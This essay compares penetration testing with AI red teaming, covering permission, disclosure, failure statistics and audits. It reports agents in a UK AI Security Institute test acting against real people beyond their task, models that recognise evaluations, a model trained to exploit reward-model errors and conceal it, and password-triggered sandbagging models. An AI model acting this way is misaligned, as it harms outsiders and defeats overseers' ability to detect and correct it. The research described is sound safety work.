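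A published bounty or disclosure policy is a form of written permission, and it protects only people who stay within its terms. Since 1986, US law has made it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no general exception for good intentions. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That instruction does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, and it does not stop companies from suing.

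A signed contract can fail to protect testers if the wrong party signs it. In September 2019 two employees of the security company Coalfire entered a county courthouse in Iowa at night, as part of a test that the state's court administration had ordered. The building belonged to the county, and the county sheriff arrested them. They faced burglary charges until prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020.

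### Tests that imitate an adversary

Penetration testers look for as many flaws as possible within the test's scope, and the people who run the system usually know about the test. In a security red-team exercise, the team imitates a particular adversary with a specific goal, such as moving money out of a bank, and also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. The red team needs only one way in and tries to stay hidden, so it may leave many flaws unexamined. Weissman's objection to chasing booty is sound when the owner wants a list of flaws, but a target makes sense when the owner wants to know whether the defenders would catch an intruder.

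People often mix the terms "red teaming" and "penetration testing". *CS18000* (Clifton, 2010) presents a red-team exercise as the typical approach to penetration testing, in which a red team attacks, a blue team runs the system and responds, and a white team supplies the ordinary workload and records the results. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act also uses the term "threat-led penetration testing" for its version of red teaming, which financial firms selected by their regulators have had to undergo at least every three years since January 2025. The testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating real groups that threaten it, and the firm's defenders are not told in advance.

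### How much do different methods miss?

If two testers examine the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the second tester has found three quarters of the first one's flaws. If the second tester found the same share of all the system's flaws, the total is about 40. If only 2 flaws are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 300.

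Austin and Williams (2011), in *One Technique Is Not Enough*, compared four ways of finding flaws in two electronic health record systems: unplanned manual attacks, manual attacks that followed a systematic plan, automated attacks, and software that analyses code without running it. Almost no flaw was found by more than one method. The planned manual attacks found the most design flaws, code analysis found the most programming errors, and automated attacks found the most flaws per hour.

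The simple estimate would be misleading here because the methods had different strengths and so were not equally likely to find a given flaw. Two systems are also a small sample. Still, an owner who had bought only one of these tests would have missed most of what the other three found. Weissman had noted that some owners hired several independent teams to get different perspectives.

### AI agents as testers

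AI agents have made additional tests much cheaper. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82 percent of its reports were correct. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Most of the older agents did worse than most of the professionals.

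Newer models are much more capable. The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a hardened, simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026). Both took over the network without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The Institute ran the models with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it had intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show how the models would do in a red-team exercise.

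Repairing flaws, already the costly part in Anderson's 1972 example, has not become cheaper as quickly as finding them. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some reports may have been too recent for a repair, and some repairs may not have been recorded yet. But a maintainer has to confirm each report, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it.

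## What has AI red teaming taken from penetration testing, and what does not carry over?

The AI red teams at Microsoft and Google grew out of the companies' security red teams. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team in 2018, recalled in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that security red teams were already well established and that his group's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's team at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to make older machine-learning models misread their inputs. The head of Google's existing red teams co-wrote the company's first long account of its AI red team, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), which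 describes the AI team as closely aligned with the traditional teams but with added AI expertise.

AI red teaming reached the public in August 2023 through a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Michigan Public (2023) traced the contest to red teaming in cybersecurity. But its 21 topics went well beyond security and included political misinformation, demographic bias and chatbots' claims to be sentient. According to ITPro Today's summary, the organisers' report found that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into false statements.

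Penetration testing is only one ancestor of AI red teaming. The term "red team" comes from military war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a Prussian game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Fabian and Crisp begin their history with American simulations of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. RAND, which developed those simulations, also ran some of the first penetration studies. Majumdar and colleagues date the term "tiger team" to the 1990s, but Anderson used it about two decades earlier.

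AI red teaming also drew on machine-learning researchers' long study of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make a model err. In one well-known case, small changes to a picture of a panda led an image-recognition system to label it a gibbon. Siva Kumar's team set out to show that such attacks mattered for real products. In 2022, the team got early access to GPT-4 and found that the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked, and he wrote that they had to start again.

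### Permission for outsiders

A company's own red team has its employer's permission, but outsiders who study the same model often break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies as of March 2024 and found that the terms of most popular systems prohibited attempts to get around a model's safeguards, whatever the motive. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during good-faith research.

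Several companies had already promised not to sue security researchers, but those promises mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They did not clearly protect someone who showed that a chatbot would produce hate speech. The Justice Department's 2022 instruction to prosecutors has a similar gap, because it defines good-faith research as work on a security flaw.

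Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorised under computer-crime law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal when it did. They argued that malicious users could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what a person had done, which others could judge afterwards. They added that universities could vet researchers in advance.

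A company's promise cannot stop a criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even for a tester. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though its authors still found the wording ambiguous.

### Limits on the test

Google's AI red team works under rules much like those Karger and Schell followed. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains that the team may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. Its members may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they may not touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They log everything they do. The log protects the testers, helps defenders tell an exercise from a real intrusion, and later shows what the defenders missed.

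Such rules bind the people running a test, but an AI agent under test may not keep to them. Karger and Schell had to worry about damaging Multics by mistake, but not about Multics attacking someone else. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an incident during a test of agents' hacking ability. The Institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which went beyond their task. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

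### Access and independence

The Multics testers and the Michigan students could read the source code of the systems they attacked, but most outsiders who test a commercial AI model can only send it messages and read the replies. When the system refuses a request, they often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut the answer off. The company can also change the model partway through a study, whereas Weissman's method required the owner to freeze the version under test. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside research used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and work without fear of losing an account.

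Even a downloaded model is harder to study than source code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process sets. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads instructions.

Independence has carried over less than the rules about scope. Developers choose which outsiders may test a model before release. Drawing on informal conversations, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes. Microsoft wrote in August 2023 that it had committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment. Its own red team is separate from the product teams that fix the problems it finds, but both work for Microsoft.

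The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) noted that companies disclose little about how they test, which makes it hard to compare exercises. Government bodies such as AISI, which tests some models before release, are the nearest counterpart to the Orange Book's evaluators.

### Reporting a flaw that many models share

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI flaws be handled through the coordinated disclosure used for ordinary software, usually with a 90-day deadline. This works best when one company can fix the problem for everyone, but AI models from different companies often have the same weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

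Majumdar and colleagues recommend central offices that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. They also recommend standard report forms and legal protection for people who file reports. All three ideas come from a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. Models that anyone can download pose a further problem because the developer cannot recall the copies. Sinha and colleagues suggest that some flaws will need longer deadlines and coordination among more parties.

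### One failure in a hundred

The Multics pointer flaw worked whenever an attacker set it up correctly. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a request it handles safely once may produce a harmful answer the next time. This inconsistency is normal for language models, but some flaws in ordinary software are also intermittent, and Weissman's testers ran live tests for those that depended on timing.

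Suppose a request leads to a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of never seeing the failure. The table gives the chance of missing it for other rates and numbers of attempts.

| Failure rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
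| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A failure in the bottom row would probably not appear in 1,000 attempts, yet it would occur about 100 times if users made the same request a million times. A tester who sees no failures in 100 attempts can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. If the tester sees one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5 percent. These figures assume that everyone makes the same request under the same conditions, but real attackers change their wording until something works.

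In Anderson's day, a single break-in was enough to show that a system was insecure. A single harmful answer from a model also proves that the failure is possible, but developers may already know that. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Developers need to know how often the failure happens in normal use and how much work it takes to cause it deliberately.

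### What counts as a flaw

A multilevel system had a written policy on who could read what, so a tester with a Secret clearance who read a Top Secret file had clearly found a flaw. By contrast, a CSET workshop on AI testing in December 2024 ended with open questions about what it means to "break" a model.

One of Microsoft's tests shows why agreement is difficult. The testers asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Any problem would be in the overall pattern rather than in a single picture, and somebody has to decide what pattern would be acceptable.

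That test had no attacker either. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone tries to get it. They use AI models to judge simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but rely on human specialists for subjects like medicine.

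CSET suggested that developers could sometimes define the few things a model may do, instead of listing everything it may not. Anderson's reference monitor took the same approach. The approach suits a tool with one purpose but would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything.

### Why retraining is not a patch

Programmers repairing Multics could change the few instructions that caused a flaw, though some of their repairs created new flaws. Retraining a model, however, adjusts weights that affect its answers on many subjects. The retrained model may handle the testers' examples correctly but still fail on similar requests, or it may get worse at something unrelated. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied adversarial inputs to image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress in preventing them.

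Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. They want to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and they do not expect the work ever to be finished. Anderson's panel had judged patching futile by the same measure, because expensive repairs added little to the attacker's costs. Whether the AI version works better depends on how much each round adds to the attacker's costs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that breaking the safeguards of most models still costs little.

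Conventional security also has permanent flaws. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general patch. Engineers block known attacks and add other layers of protection. AI developers do much the same when they put filters around a model or limit the data and tools it can reach.

### When the model suspects a test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, a problem that Anderson's panel did not face. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which advanced models recognised an evaluation and behaved differently during it. Testers therefore have less reason to assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also do so in ordinary use. The closest precedent in Multics was the trap door that did nothing until someone typed its password.

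Developers can also monitor a model while it is in use, typically by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible appear to be weakening.

### Searching for a planted objective

Karger and Schell planted their trap doors to see whether anyone would find them. In 2025 Anthropic tried something similar with a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the original exercise. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in this scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without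 knowing its hidden objective.

Three of the four teams found it, and all three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it. This suggests that access made the difference, but with only four teams it is hard to separate access from skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges that human auditors vary in ability, as Anderson had said of tiger teams, and that nobody can repeat a game once they know the answer. Its solution was to have AI agents do the auditing.

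Anthropic's teams had an easier task than Honeywell in some ways. They knew they were looking for something, while Honeywell was shipping a product. The hidden objective also affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, whereas a trap door stays inactive until someone triggers it.

A later exercise came closer to the Multics case. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbagging.

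The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, which brought their score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team could remove the hidden behaviour more reliably than it could detect it. Recompiling Multics from clean source would likewise have removed Karger and Schell's trap doors without anyone finding them. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

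### Should the two practices merge?

Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether it is in the AI model or in the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers described the stage at which testers and the system's owner agree on terms, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

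The review covers only published work, and companies keep most of their exercises private. Google's teams already work together. The traditional red team sometimes gets the AI team into an internal system so that the AI team can attack from there. Microsoft's experience also supports the case for merging. By October 2024 its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products and found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one video-processing product, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software.

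People on the other side of the debate think AI systems are different enough to need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and worry that cybersecurity rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Majumdar and colleagues object instead that AI red teaming concentrates too much on attacking finished models. They want it to begin before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. They would borrow much from cybersecurity but concede that its methods may not transfer fully.

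Their version is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had already warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

The case for merging is most convincing where there is an intruder, such as a thief who uses an AI assistant to reach a company's files. It is weaker for biased pictures or bad medical advice, where a security team can contribute careful rules and records but has no special knowledge of the harm. An AI agent that acts against its developers' wishes fits neither case well. Sinha and colleagues compare it to an insider threat, like Anderson's malicious user, who also had legitimate access. In 2025, the year before the incident at AISI, they thought such systems currently posed very little risk.
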